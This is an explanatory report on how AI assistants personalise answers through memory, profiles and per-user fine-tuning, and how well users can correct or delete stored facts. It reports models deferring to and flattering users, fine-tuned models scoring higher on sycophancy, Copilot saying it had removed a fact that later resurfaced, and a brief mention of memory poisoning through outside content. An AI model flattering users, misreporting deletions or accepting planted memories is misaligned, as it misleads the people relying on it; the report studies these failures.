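After the last session, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could ask the assistant for suggestions, some physically impossible. They believed they would earn a bonus for valid uses. The personalised groups accepted no more impossible suggestions than the control group, within the precision of the test. The memory group accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions per person. The effect size was d = 0.17, where d is the difference between two groups divided by the variation that the statistical model leaves unexplained.

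This last result is exploratory and may be due to chance, because the researchers did not plan the comparison in advance or correct for the number of comparisons they made. Even if it is real, a user who accepts plausible suggestions but not impossible ones is acting reasonably and is hardly relying on the assistant too much.

The results from the conversations differed from those of the questionnaires. The number of personal details that people disclosed rose in every group, but faster in the memory group. The average over the five days was 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction. People may tell an assistant with a memory more about themselves without noticing. If so, the effect would reinforce itself, because each new detail gives the assistant more to use in the next chat.

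### A difference that began before there was any memory

Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would act on the chatbot's advice. One of the clearest differences appeared in the first session, when the memory group's ratings were 0.34 points below the control group's and the survey group's were 0.39 points below.

For the memory group, this can't be an effect of memory, because the chatbot's slot for a summary of earlier conversations was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a machine that seems to know them before they have built up any rapport. That could apply to the survey group, whose chatbot did have information about its users. For the memory group, Akbulut and colleagues give a simpler explanation in a footnote, which is that both personalised chatbots had instructions on how to personalise and the control chatbot had none.

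The published prompts support this. The personalised chatbots' prompt stated that they had the user's personal context and that very few of their answers should be generic. A model that follows this prompt without any information about the user might imply that it has some, or ask more questions and give less advice. The personalised prompt also included an instruction to match the user's tone, which the control prompt, as printed, did not. The two personalised groups differed greatly in what information their chatbots had on the first day, yet their ratings were only 0.05 points apart. This suggests that the instructions caused most of the difference from the control group.

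The first day of the trial accidentally tested an instruction to personalise without any facts about the person, which Jain and colleagues' experiment did not. The trial measured willingness to follow advice, not sycophancy, so it doesn't prove their suspicion about the instruction. But it makes it more plausible that the text a developer writes around c_u can change an answer as much as c_u itself.

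After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before. Personalisation can't be the general cause, because the control chatbot had no personal information. In the survey group, comfort with friends and experts held steady. The researchers guess that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, and is therefore less of a substitute for a friend.

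### Weighing the benefits against the harms

Stored information helps most clearly when an answer depends on a fact that the user would otherwise have to repeat. A recipe for Ana is useless if it contains beef, and the better models in PersistBench used such facts almost every time. The benefits are harder to find in relationship advice, where participants in the DeepMind trial didn't find the personalised chatbots more useful or competent than the ordinary one. Each day's topic gave them good reason to explain their situation during the chat, so stored facts may have added little.

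Whether memory helps more often than it harms depends on what people ask, which failure rates don't measure. Suppose, with invented proportions, that out of 1,000 requests, 100 need a stored fact and ten resemble the sycophancy cases in PersistBench. At Claude Opus 4.5's rates, memory would fully serve 98 of the 100, and between five and nine of the ten would get a bad answer (the range comes from the rule of three answers). The good answers would greatly outnumber the bad ones, but they would mostly save the user a sentence of typing, while a bad one might confirm a belief on which she is about to stake her savings. In PersistBench, models deferred to the user most often on financial questions, although the benchmark included only four such questions.

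This is a reason to use memory for some requests but not others. Ana gains a good deal when the assistant remembers her diet as she plans dinner. When she asks who was right in a quarrel with her sister, she gains less and risks more if it remembers her side, so she might do better with a chat that has no access to her history.

The evidence is weakest on long-term use. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people in each group, to detect effects of d = 0.30 or more, but ended up with about 330. They could have missed smaller effects in many of their comparisons. Five days is also a short time to become attached to an assistant or stop questioning it. A small daily effect might fade as the novelty wears off, or accumulate over a year.

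The chatbots in the trial used only what people had stated and were told not to speculate about anything else. Commercial assistants that write profiles from years of chats may infer much more. The trial also didn't vary how sycophantic the chatbots were, and the researchers point out that sycophancy and personalisation could strengthen each other.

Jain and colleagues built their profiles with a simple prompting method from earlier research, because companies don't offer their memory features through the interface that researchers use. Most of the models in these tests now have successors, and GPT-5.1's result suggests that these may behave differently. The students' chats covered two weeks. Jain and colleagues expect models to mirror their users more strongly after a longer period, but they had no data to check this.

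## Fine-tuning a model for one user, and what people prefer

Memory features change what the model reads, and the model can misuse that information. A developer can instead change the model's weights for Ana, so that it tends to suggest fish and keep its introductions short without reading any note about her. Changing all the weights would take a lot of storage, because every user would need a separate copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes.

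### Two thin matrices in place of a large one

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes the separate copies unnecessary. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, large tables of numbers by which the model multiplies the signals passing through it. Take a matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds a change made from two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. A signal v then produces

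h = Wv + BAv.

The product BA has the same shape as W, but the developer stores only the r(d + k) numbers in B and A. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A model with 32 layers and an adapter on two such matrices in each layer would need about 4.2 million numbers per user, or roughly 8 megabytes.

The number r is the rank, and a low rank limits what the change can do. Suppose r is 1, B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (3, 1, 0). Their product has the rows (3, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (6, 2, 0). It has nine entries computed from six numbers, but every row is a multiple of (3, 1, 0). At rank 8, every row of the change is a sum of multiples of the same eight rows. The method can therefore only work if a change this limited can capture what sets Ana apart from other users.

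Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, proposed giving every user an adapter of this kind. They called the method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They first train the shared model on the task with data from many other people. Then they freeze it and train an adapter on one user's history H_u, choosing

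Δ_u = the Δ that minimises −Σ log π_(θ+Δ)(y | x), summed over the pairs (x, y) in H_u.

Training adjusts the adapter to make the user's past answers as probable as possible. It never produces a sentence such as "lives in Leeds" that Ana could read or edit.

### Learning from choices

Ana can say which of two answers she prefers, even if she doesn't know that she dislikes long introductions. Preference training learns from such choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version called P-DPO (personalised direct preference optimisation), which learns a set of vectors for each user along with new weights for the shared model.

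For a request x, let y⁺ be the answer that user u preferred and y⁻ the one she rejected. Let π₀ be the model before this training and π the model during it. Define the margin

m(u) = β [log (π(y⁺ | x, u) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x, u) / π₀(y⁻ | x))].

Each ratio measures how much the training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer. The margin is positive if the preferred answer has gained more than the rejected one. P-DPO minimises the average over all comparisons of

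−[α log σ(m(u)) + (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

Before training, m = 0 and σ(m) = 0.5. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, m = β log 4. With β = 1, this raises σ(m) to 0.8 and lowers the penalty −log σ(m) from 0.69 to 0.22. With a smaller β, the model must move further from π₀ to get the same reduction.

The term with u₀ applies the same comparison to a generic user. This gives the system a default for people who have never rated anything, and α sets how much weight the individual user has relative to that default.

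The user's part of the model is a soft prompt, a set of learned vectors that the software places in front of the request as if they were words. Kirk and colleagues used ten vectors per person. The system learns K sets of ten vectors that all users share, and K weights for each user for mixing those sets. It therefore only has to estimate Ana's K weights from her few dozen ratings, rather than ten separate vectors.

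In the notation used earlier, the result is π_θ′(y | s, e_u, x), where θ′ is the same for everyone and e_u is the user's soft prompt. Although the researchers call the method personalised fine-tuning, the part that differs between users is in the model's input, like a memory entry, except that it isn't text.

### The same people, two years later

In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had talked to 21 language models and rated their answers, for a dataset called PRISM. They also described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave. Kirk and colleagues trained models on these ratings, then invited the participants back in September 2025. The 530 who took part came from 52 countries, and each tested four models:

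- the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, as Meta released it
- the same model after fine-tuning on the pooled ratings, with nothing specific to any user
- the same model after P-DPO, with the participant's own soft prompt
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its system prompt

Participants saw the models only under labels such as "Model A", which the researchers reassigned for every trial. In each of the four trials, participants typed one opening request, compared the four answers and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and named the most they would pay for a week's subscription. The trials covered a free topic, something important to the participant, a controversial subject and emotional wellbeing. The 2023 conversations had covered all of these except emotional wellbeing.

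| Model | First choices | Length of first answer (characters) | Rating out of 100, against base | Weekly price, against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised fine-tuning | 31.8% | about 355 | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | about 355 | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 306 | – | – |
| Personalised prompting | 17.7% | 262 | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

People liked the fine-tuned models best and the model given a description of the user least. The ranking was the same after the full conversations, and the fine-tuned models also did better on emotional wellbeing. The prices were hypothetical.

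### Where the gain came from

Most of the gain came from pooled training rather than from adapting to the individual. Pooled training raised the share of first choices by 6.5 points over the base model, and personalised training raised it by 9.8. Ratings rose by 4.33 points out of 100 with pooled training and 5.78 with personalised training. The difference of about 1.5 points in ratings between the two fine-tuned models was statistically significant. Their difference in first choices just missed significance after correction, and their difference in final rankings was far from significant.

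The pooled model had some advantages that a model for strangers would lack. Its training data included ratings from the people who now tested it. Kirk and colleagues add that people whose new requests resemble their old ones in subject and style may get answers that suit them for that reason alone. A pooled model could then adapt to Ana without any record of who she is.

Length explains much of the rest. Across all the models, each additional 100 characters in a first answer was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant chose it. The prompted model's first answers were 44 characters shorter than the base model's. Length alone would therefore put its odds at 1.57^(−0.44), or 0.82, times the base model's, and the actual figure was 0.80. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the prompted model's deficit in choices and rankings was no longer significant.

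The same calculation gives the fine-tuned models an expected ratio of 1.25 for their extra 49 characters. The actual ratios were 1.31 with pooled training and 1.46 with personalised training, so length could account for most of the pooled model's advantage but not all of the personalised model's. Some people may prefer longer answers because they contain more, so length may be part of what makes an answer better for them.

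The low score for prompting also combines two very different prompts. Half of the participants got a model prompted only with demographic details such as their age, gender and employment. The other half got one prompted with a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, old conversations and ratings. Kirk and colleagues call the differences between their prompting conditions minimal, but the average ratings were 52 for the demographic prompt and 59 for the profile. Personalised fine-tuning averaged 65, which puts the base model at about 59 as well. On these rounded averages, the profile made no difference, and the demographic prompt caused the whole deficit. An assistant told only that Ana is a 34-year-old woman with a job has little to adapt to except stereotypes.

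Even the profile was simpler than what companies offer. The system did not search old chats or update its notes, and Kirk and colleagues had not optimised the prompts. They expect prompting to work better in the strongest models, and the better models in PersistBench used the memories they needed almost every time. But none of the prompting conditions matched the personalised model with eight billion weights, even though half of them used a model with 70 billion.

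In PRISM-X, ratings from many people improved a small model's answers more than a short description of the user did, and the user's own ratings added a little. This doesn't show that fine-tuning would beat ChatGPT's or Claude's memory.

### What the training rewarded

Fine-tuning on people's choices also strengthens other traits they like. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The fine-tuned models scored 0.50 higher on sycophancy than the other two, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (behaving like a friend rather than a tool) and 0.46 higher on specificity. Participants rated answers higher when they showed more of any of these traits, even after adjustment for length.

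Multiplying each trait's increase by its link with the ratings gives a rough estimate of how much it contributed. Each extra point of specificity was associated with 4.88 more rating points, so the increase of 0.46 corresponds to about 2.2 rating points. The estimates for sycophancy and relationship-seeking are about 1.1 and 0.7. The experiment can't establish that these links are causal, but if they are, specificity contributed the most of the three traits, and sycophancy contributed about half as much.

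The scores compare both fine-tuned models with the other two, so they don't show that personalisation in particular makes a model flatter its user. Pooled training may have the same effect. Keeping the weights frozen doesn't protect against flattery either, since text profiles made several models more reluctant to criticise the students in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

Sycophancy also grew within conversations. When a model flattered the user in one turn, the user tended to be slightly more effusive in the next, and the model became more effusive in return. Each trial lasted two minutes, which is too short to show how this would affect someone over a year. The ratings measure what people enjoyed at the time, and a user who enjoys hearing that her quarrel with her sister wasn't her fault may be worse off for hearing it.

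### What people say about personalisation

After the trials, participants rated six methods of personalisation for usefulness, comfort and sense of autonomy, which the researchers combined into a score out of 100. Active methods, in which people state their preferences or rate answers, averaged 74.2. Passive methods, in which the system infers things about them, averaged 52.5. Psychological characteristics and physiological responses were the least acceptable sources. Chat history came in between, because people found it useful but felt it took away some of their control.

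By this measure, people like custom instructions, while memory that a system writes in the background is closer to something they only tolerate. P-DPO learns from ratings that people give deliberately, so Kirk and colleagues count it among the acceptable methods. But the survey covered the source of the information, not whether people could later read what the system had learned. Someone happy to rate answers might feel differently if the system stores what it learns in ten vectors she can't inspect.

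Stated preferences changed little over the two years. Most participants (92.0%) agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their views. Meanwhile, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. But people readily agree with their own words, and 46.8% edited theirs when offered the chance, though mostly by small amounts. Personalised guidance was the only preference that became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

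This stability helps explain how ratings from 2023 could still improve answers in 2025. It applies to how people want an assistant to behave, not to facts about their lives. Ana's taste for short answers may last for years, while her address changed within three months. A slow and costly method of updating therefore suits her taste better than her address.

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, since developers often test personalisation on simulated users. The simulated users ranked the four models in nearly the same order as the real participants, but were much worse at predicting individual preferences. Given a participant's actual conversations, GPT-4o identified that person's favourite model 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When the simulated users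 held their own conversations, they ranked whichever model was listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and whichever was listed last as best in 7.2%. A simulated test can therefore identify the model people like most on average but miss the individual preferences that personalisation is meant to serve.

### Retrieval against adapters on LaMP

Researchers had compared putting text in the prompt with per-user training before, mostly on LaMP, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a particular person would choose or write. The two best-known results appear to conflict. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that average improvements over a model without personalisation were 14.92% with retrieval, 1.07% with per-user adapters, and 15.98% with both. Tan and colleagues reported that OPPU beat the existing prompt-based methods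 on all seven tasks they tested.

The two studies tested very different users. Tan and colleagues chose the 100 people with the longest histories in each task, and in most tasks these people each had hundreds of past items. Salemi and Zamani used the benchmark's ordinary users and found that adapters helped more when a user had more data. An adapter has to learn a person's habits from her records alone, while retrieval can work with one relevant record. Salemi and Zamani conclude that retrieval suits new users better. They also found that adapters gave the largest gain on a private collection of emails, perhaps because the model had already seen much of the public data during its original training.

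OPPU's own results reduce the conflict further, because the winning version usually combined an adapter with retrieval or a text profile. The adapter alone beat the best retrieval setting on only two of the seven tasks, predicting product ratings and writing paper titles. For film tags, the shared model was right 47.8% of the time without personalisation, 60.0% with the adapter, 62.2% with four retrieved items and 64.5% with both. On average, adding an adapter to retrieval improved results by 2.48%, and adding retrieval to an adapter improved them by 1.93%.

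Adapters did better than retrieval when the history contained nothing close to the request. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 past items least similar to the request. On the citation task, accuracy with retrieval fell to 62.6% from 65.9%, which was also the accuracy without personalisation. With the adapter alone, it stayed at 68.3%. On rewriting tweets, however, retrieval still did better even with irrelevant items, probably because any tweet by the same person shows how they write.

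### Results from 2025 and 2026

Training a separate adapter for each user takes time. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by training a hypernetwork, a model that outputs the weights of an adapter. The system writes a summary of the user, adds a few relevant items from her history and turns the result into a vector. The hypernetwork uses this vector to produce B and A for every adapted matrix in a single pass, 33 times faster than OPPU. If Ana corrected "Leeds" to "Lyon" in the summary, the system could generate a new adapter immediately, though she still couldn't read the adapter to check that it reflected the correction.

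On LaMP's classification tasks, the generated adapters were right 58.0% of the time on average. Inserting the whole history as text gave 57.5%, OPPU 56.8% and a text profile 56.5%. Retrieving two items gave 50.7%, barely above the 50.5% of the model without personalisation. The top four methods were within 1.5 points of each other, and inserting the whole history did better than the generated adapters on citations and news categories for users unlike those in the training data. The main advantage of the adapters was speed, as they took about 40 milliseconds per answer, compared with 462 for the whole history.

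Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, separated two things that such comparisons often mix, learning the task and learning about the user. They trained one adapter per task on many people's records and tested it on people it had never seen:

| Task | Released model | With retrieval | With pooled adapter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which paper the researcher cited | 50.0% | 54.9% | 53.6% | 71.6% |
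| Film tags | 13.6% | 27.8% | 46.8% | 54.7% |
| News categories | 25.6% | 54.2% | 64.6% | 74.1% |
| Star ratings | 43.7% | 64.8% | 71.2% | 78.4% |

The pooled adapter contains no information about the person in the test, yet it beat retrieval on six of LaMP's seven tasks. The exception was the citation task, because only the researcher's own papers give any clue to the answer. On that task, each method helped little on its own, but combining them helped a great deal, which suggests that pooled training had taught the model how to use the retrieved papers. As in PRISM-X, much of the apparent benefit of personal training may come from training on everybody's data.

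Geyko and colleagues then trained a personal adapter on top of a pooled one. This raised accuracy on film tags by 12.7 points across all requests but changed most other results little or not at all. To check whether the gain came from the user's own data, they trained adapters on another user's history, which raised accuracy by only 1.2 points. Averaged over users instead of requests, the gain from personal adapters was 3.0 points, because a few people with long histories supplied many of the requests. The eight users with 100 or more records gained 17 points on average, while those with fewer gained between 0 and 4.

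Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DPPM*, generate adapters from a history that contains changes of mind. Their system turns each stretch of conversation into vectors and combines them in two ways. A weighted average over the whole history keeps old remarks from fading merely because others followed, and a separate process goes through the stretches in order so that a later remark can revise an earlier one. Ana's vegetarian years and her July mackerel would ideally both leave a trace. These are the shares of questions that a small model, Qwen3-4B, answered correctly on PrefEval and PersonaMem-v2, another benchmark for remembering users:

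| Information about the user | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Whole history as text | 33.0% | 45.3% |
| Retrieved passages | 32.5% | 58.0% |
| Mem0's entries | 30.5% | 75.5% |
| DPPM adapter | 54.2% | 86.8% |
| The benchmark's own correct notes | 61.1% | 93.5% |

Chen and colleagues trained DPPM separately for each benchmark, on thousands of that benchmark's questions and answers, so it could learn what kind of answer counts as correct. The text methods apparently lacked this advantage. The training data excluded the people in the PersonaMem-v2 test and the topics in the PrefEval test, but its questions were in the same style as the test questions.

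The last row matters more for the choice between text and weights, because the same small model did better when given the correct facts about the user, presumably in its prompt, than it did with any adapter. The text methods therefore fell short mostly because they failed to write or find the right note.

### Why the tests disagree

The result of comparing fine-tuning with text in the prompt depends on what the shared model could already do, how much history each user has, and how well the retrieval method searches that history. If the model has never learned the task, any training will look good, even training on other users' data. OPPU's adapter beats retrieval on four of the seven tasks when retrieval supplies one item, but on only two when it supplies whichever number of items works best.

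The tests also reward different things. LaMP compares an answer with what the person chose or wrote, so it rewards learning that person's habits. LoCoMo tests recall of facts from old conversations, which favours methods that store the original text. A method could predict all of Ana's star ratings correctly and still fail to recall which city she lives in. PRISM-X is based on which answers people say they prefer, so it also rewards length and flattery, which the other two would not.

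### Vectors in place of notes

Das, Amballa and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of question in *Latent Personal Memory*, using a method that keeps the main model's weights frozen. The method stores each user as a matrix, whose rows are called slots. It goes through the user's history piece by piece, adjusting the slots so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. In one test, each user's matrix held about 65,000 numbers, however long the history was.

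When she asks something, a small network that all users share compares the request with the slots. In simplified form it computes

P = softmax(q Kᵀ / √n) V,

where q is a vector for the request, n is its length, and K and V are two transformed versions of M_u. The softmax turns the similarities between the request and the slots into positive weights that add up to 1, and P is the average of the slots under those weights. After some further processing, P becomes a soft prompt in front of the request. A question about dinner therefore draws on a different mixture of slots from a question about work.

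With Qwen3-8B, Latent Personal Memory answered 48.2% of the questions in the first version of PersonaMem correctly, against 44.5% for retrieval, 44.3% for LoRA and 53.3% for the whole history as text. PersonaMem has only 20 users, so small differences mean little. The method scored 80.8% at explaining why a user's preferences had changed, against 64.9% for retrieval, but only 35.6% at recalling facts, against 52.7%. The gap was also large on LoCoMo, which consists largely of factual questions. There, the whole conversation scored 71.1% and retrieval 51.4%, while Latent Personal Memory and LoRA both scored about 33%. Learned numbers seem to store changes in a user's preferences better than they store facts.

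Das and colleagues call their slots interpretable, unlike LoRA or ordinary soft prompts. Even if a researcher can work out what a slot roughly stands for, Ana can't read it as she reads "is vegetarian", or change one word of it. A frozen model is therefore no guarantee that she can see what the system knows about her. The methods differ in two separate respects, whether the shared weights change and whether the personal part is text:

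| Method | Main model's weights | What differs between users |
|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions and memory | frozen | readable text |
| Latent Personal Memory | frozen | learned vectors |
| P-DPO | changed once for everyone | a learned soft prompt |
| OPPU | trained on the task, then frozen | a trained adapter |
| Hypernetwork | frozen | an adapter made from a readable profile |

A model's other behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. With Latent Personal Memory, Qwen3-8B's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 92.3 to 90.8, almost exactly as much as with LoRA, though its score on a test of general knowledge rose slightly.

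### Training on a phone

One argument for adapters is privacy. If a user's phone both trains the adapter and runs the model, the user's history never has to leave the phone. Geyko and colleagues tried this on an iPhone 17 Pro with SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, which they compressed to four bits each. When tagging films, the model was right 48.6% of the time with adapters trained on the phone and 48.8% with adapters trained on a server.

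LoRA makes this possible by saving memory, but it saves much less computation. The phone trains only the thin matrices, but at every step it must still run the text forwards through the frozen model and send corrections back through it. The frozen part took at least 93% of the time. Geyko and colleagues also found that Apple's software contained a fast routine for the backward pass that was broken and never used. Repairing it made training 1.47 times faster.

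Training on a phone is quick when the user's history is short. The film-tagging histories had a median of 36 records, and training took a median of three minutes. Longer histories can take hours and use much of the battery. A history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge, and one of 550 took about three hours and 80%. One of 987 emptied a full battery a little over halfway through training. With the phone plugged in, the longest history took more than seven hours. The phone slows to about half its initial speed as it heats up, mostly within the first few minutes, and pausing to let it cool made training take longer overall.

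Apple's system also requires the app to stay open with the screen on, so the phone can't train the model in the background while Ana sleeps, although it can sort her photos then. With the recipe Geyko and colleagues used, adding her latest chats would take another three passes over the history.

Privacy is incomplete as well. The phone adds its personal adapter to a model that a server has already trained on other people's records for the same task, and most of the improvement on LaMP came from that shared training. A company could use volunteers' data for it, but the volunteers' histories would still have to leave their phones. The model must also fit into about six gigabytes of memory, the phone's limit for one app. Qwen3-8B fitted only when the training examples were kept shorter than nearly all of the reviews.

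## Correcting, limiting and deleting what the assistant knows

An assistant may store "Ana is vegetarian" in her custom instructions, a memory entry, a profile and an old chat. If the developer has fine-tuned an adapter for her, its weights may also reflect her diet. If she wants to change only this fact, how easily she can do so depends on where it is stored.

### Four tests of control

Ana has control over a stored fact if she can change it without disturbing the others, and if the assistant's answers then change accordingly. She may also want to undo the change, for instance if she gives up fish again, or to confine the fact to some chats, so that her diet affects recipes but not cover letters. The five places for personal information do unequally well on these four tests:

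| Where the fact is | Change it alone | Answers change accordingly | Undo the change | Confine it to some chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom instructions | Yes, by editing the text | Usually, at least in new chats | Yes, by retyping the old text | Yes, with project instructions |
| Memory entry | Yes, if there is only one copy | Not if another entry or an old chat still has the old fact | Yes, by retyping it | Yes, with separate project memories |
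| Profile | Yes, by submitting a correction | Usually, but a later rewrite may bring the old fact back | Only roughly, by another correction | Yes, with separate project memories |
| Past chats | No, only by deleting messages or whole chats | Not if other chats contain the same fact | No | Yes, with projects or by turning search off |
| Per-user adapter | No, only by further training | Uncertain without testing | Yes, if the developer kept the old adapter | Yes, by loading it only in some chats |

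The adapter does worst on the first test and fairly well on the last two. A developer who keeps the old adapter file can restore the earlier behaviour exactly, but the old wording of a profile may be lost for good once a model has rewritten it twice.

### The controls in ChatGPT and Claude

Both companies offer several controls whose names sound alike but which leave different things behind. This is how OpenAI and Anthropic describe them:

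| Control | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the fact | The chat, file or email it came from |
| ChatGPT: delete a saved memory | Prevents future use of the entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT: turn off "Reference chat history" | Schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
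| ChatGPT: "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes what the summary shows and turns memory off | The chats |
| ChatGPT: temporary chat | Creates no memories | Existing memories, which it may use unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" |
| Claude: edit or delete a topic | Changes or removes it for all later conversations | The chats |
| Claude: pause memory | Stops Claude from using or making memories | Existing memories |
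| Claude: reset memory | Permanently deletes all memories, including those of projects | The chats |
| Claude: incognito chat | Keeps the chat out of the history and the memory | On business plans, a copy for at least 30 days |

"Don't mention this again" is the weakest of these options. OpenAI promises fewer references to the fact, but an answer can depend on a fact without mentioning it. If Ana picks this option for "vegetarian", ChatGPT might stop bringing up her diet but still suggest lentils because she is vegetarian.

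Claude and ChatGPT also differ in how they treat conversations held while memory is off. Claude never adds conversations held during a pause to its memory, even after the user resumes it. Once a user turns ChatGPT's memory back on, it may create new memories from any chats still in the history. For a single private conversation in ChatGPT, a temporary chat is therefore safer than switching memory off, provided the user doesn't save it afterwards, which would turn it into a regular chat.

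Under Claude's new memory system, entries made from a conversation stay after the conversation is deleted, until the user deletes them separately, as in ChatGPT. Under the old daily summaries, which some Enterprise customers still have, Claude removed a deleted conversation from its memory within 24 hours.

A user can confine information by keeping it in a project. ChatGPT's project-only setting stops chats inside the project from referring to chats outside it, and vice versa. ChatGPT's locked chats can draw on the user's regular memory, but new messages in them don't personalise other chats unless the user permanently unlocks the conversation. OpenAI's one exception to all these settings is a limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

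Claude users can also export their memory as a backup or to move it to another assistant. They can use the backup to undo a mistaken reset, though Anthropic calls the import feature experimental. Loading an old export can also restore information the user has since deleted or corrected. If Ana exports a memory that lists her as vegetarian in June, corrects the entry in July and loads the June copy into another assistant in August, that assistant will have the outdated entry.

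Some unwanted entries don't come from the user. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reports many real attempts to use outside content to plant lasting recommendations in assistants' memories, so it is worth checking the entries occasionally and deleting any that seem unfamiliar.

### Ana deletes "vegetarian"

Suppose Ana corrects her custom instructions, then opens ChatGPT's saved memories and deletes "is vegetarian". Her message from March about her diet is still in her chat history. If ChatGPT is allowed to refer to past chats, it can find that message when she next asks for dinner ideas. The background process that updates her profile also draws on her chats, and could add the same fact again.

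OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* says that fully removing something means deleting both the saved memory and the chat where the user first shared it. The company's main help page on memory now has a longer list that includes the memory summary, archived chats, files in the user's library and connected apps. If Ana has connected her email and gets a weekly vegetarian recipe newsletter, deleting the March chat won't be enough.

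In Claude, she would delete the topic. Anthropic describes no background process like ChatGPT's, so the topic should stay deleted unless she mentions her old diet again. But if she has a paid plan, Claude can still search the March chat.

Deletion also wouldn't do what she wants, because the assistant could then suggest steak. With a correction to "eats fish but not meat", the assistant would have her current diet to work from, and any later rewrite would have a newer statement to weigh against the one from March.

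### Whether deleted facts come back

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested deletion in five commercial products in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each and gave them unusual details, such as rare illnesses, so that a model could hardly guess them. The accounts revealed these details in ordinary chats. The researchers then deleted either the chats alone or the chats and the memories, and asked about each attribute directly: did the assistant remember it, and if so, what was it? They repeated the test after giving the products the same details in pasted text. These are the shares of answers that revealed the right detail:

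| Product | Chats deleted, memories kept | Both deleted | Both deleted, details from pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

After full deletion, Replika, a companion app, still revealed 13.4% of the details from ordinary chats. ChatGPT revealed facts including a bowel disease, a visa approval and an estrangement from parents.

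The researchers waited only 48 hours after deleting everything. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to spread through its systems, so the result shows only that deletion wasn't immediate. The researchers couldn't find Gemini's control for deleting memories, so they deleted the chats in both conditions, yet the rate fell from 10.3% to zero. The wait may explain the difference, or it may be chance. Copilot's rate fell from 23.8% to 1.9% between two sets of accounts with the same method of deletion, which shows how unstable results from two invented people can be.

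Guessing may also account for part of the rates, since the number of adults in a household is easier to guess than a bowel disease. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) checks for this by running each test twice, once with an agent that saw the secret and once with an otherwise identical agent that never did. Any correct answer from the second agent must be a guess.

### Asking the assistant to forget

Many people will type "forget that I'm vegetarian" into the chat instead of opening the settings. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, built BEMULA, a benchmark for such requests. It has 50 long conversations containing 135 requests, and each conversation has a copy in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembered that fact in the copy, so a system with a bad memory can't score well.

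The researchers asked directly for the deleted fact, then tried to extract it by indirect means such as role play. They also checked whether the system still knew three unrelated facts. These are some of the results with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026:

| Memory system | Gave the right answer after the request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
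| A-Mem | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LangMem | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| None, whole conversation as text | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |

Requests to forget a fact mostly had no effect on Mem0, and its wrong answers usually stated the fact word for word. LangMem forgot more of what it should, but also deleted facts the requests hadn't mentioned, such as the user's street address. Some systems cannot delete anything, so they store the request to forget as another message.

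No system fully passed more than 1.5% of the requests, which is two out of 135. This measure is very strict, because a request about a single fact comes with around eleven questions and the system must get all of them right. A system that answered 90% of questions correctly would pass only 0.9¹¹, or 31%, of such requests if its errors were independent. The pass rate therefore exaggerates the problem, but the rates in the table are also poor.

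Ana's case is one of the easier ones. When users asked a system to replace a fact rather than erase it, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time with the two stronger models. The old value usually stayed in the store, and indirect questions could still reveal it. That may not matter to Ana, who only wants mackerel recipes, but it would matter very much to somebody who had corrected an old address because of a violent former partner.

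Commercial assistants can fail in the same way. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, shows a conversation in which Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it would not retain it, but the fact then came back from the chat history. Her examples from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini show that this can happen, but not how often.

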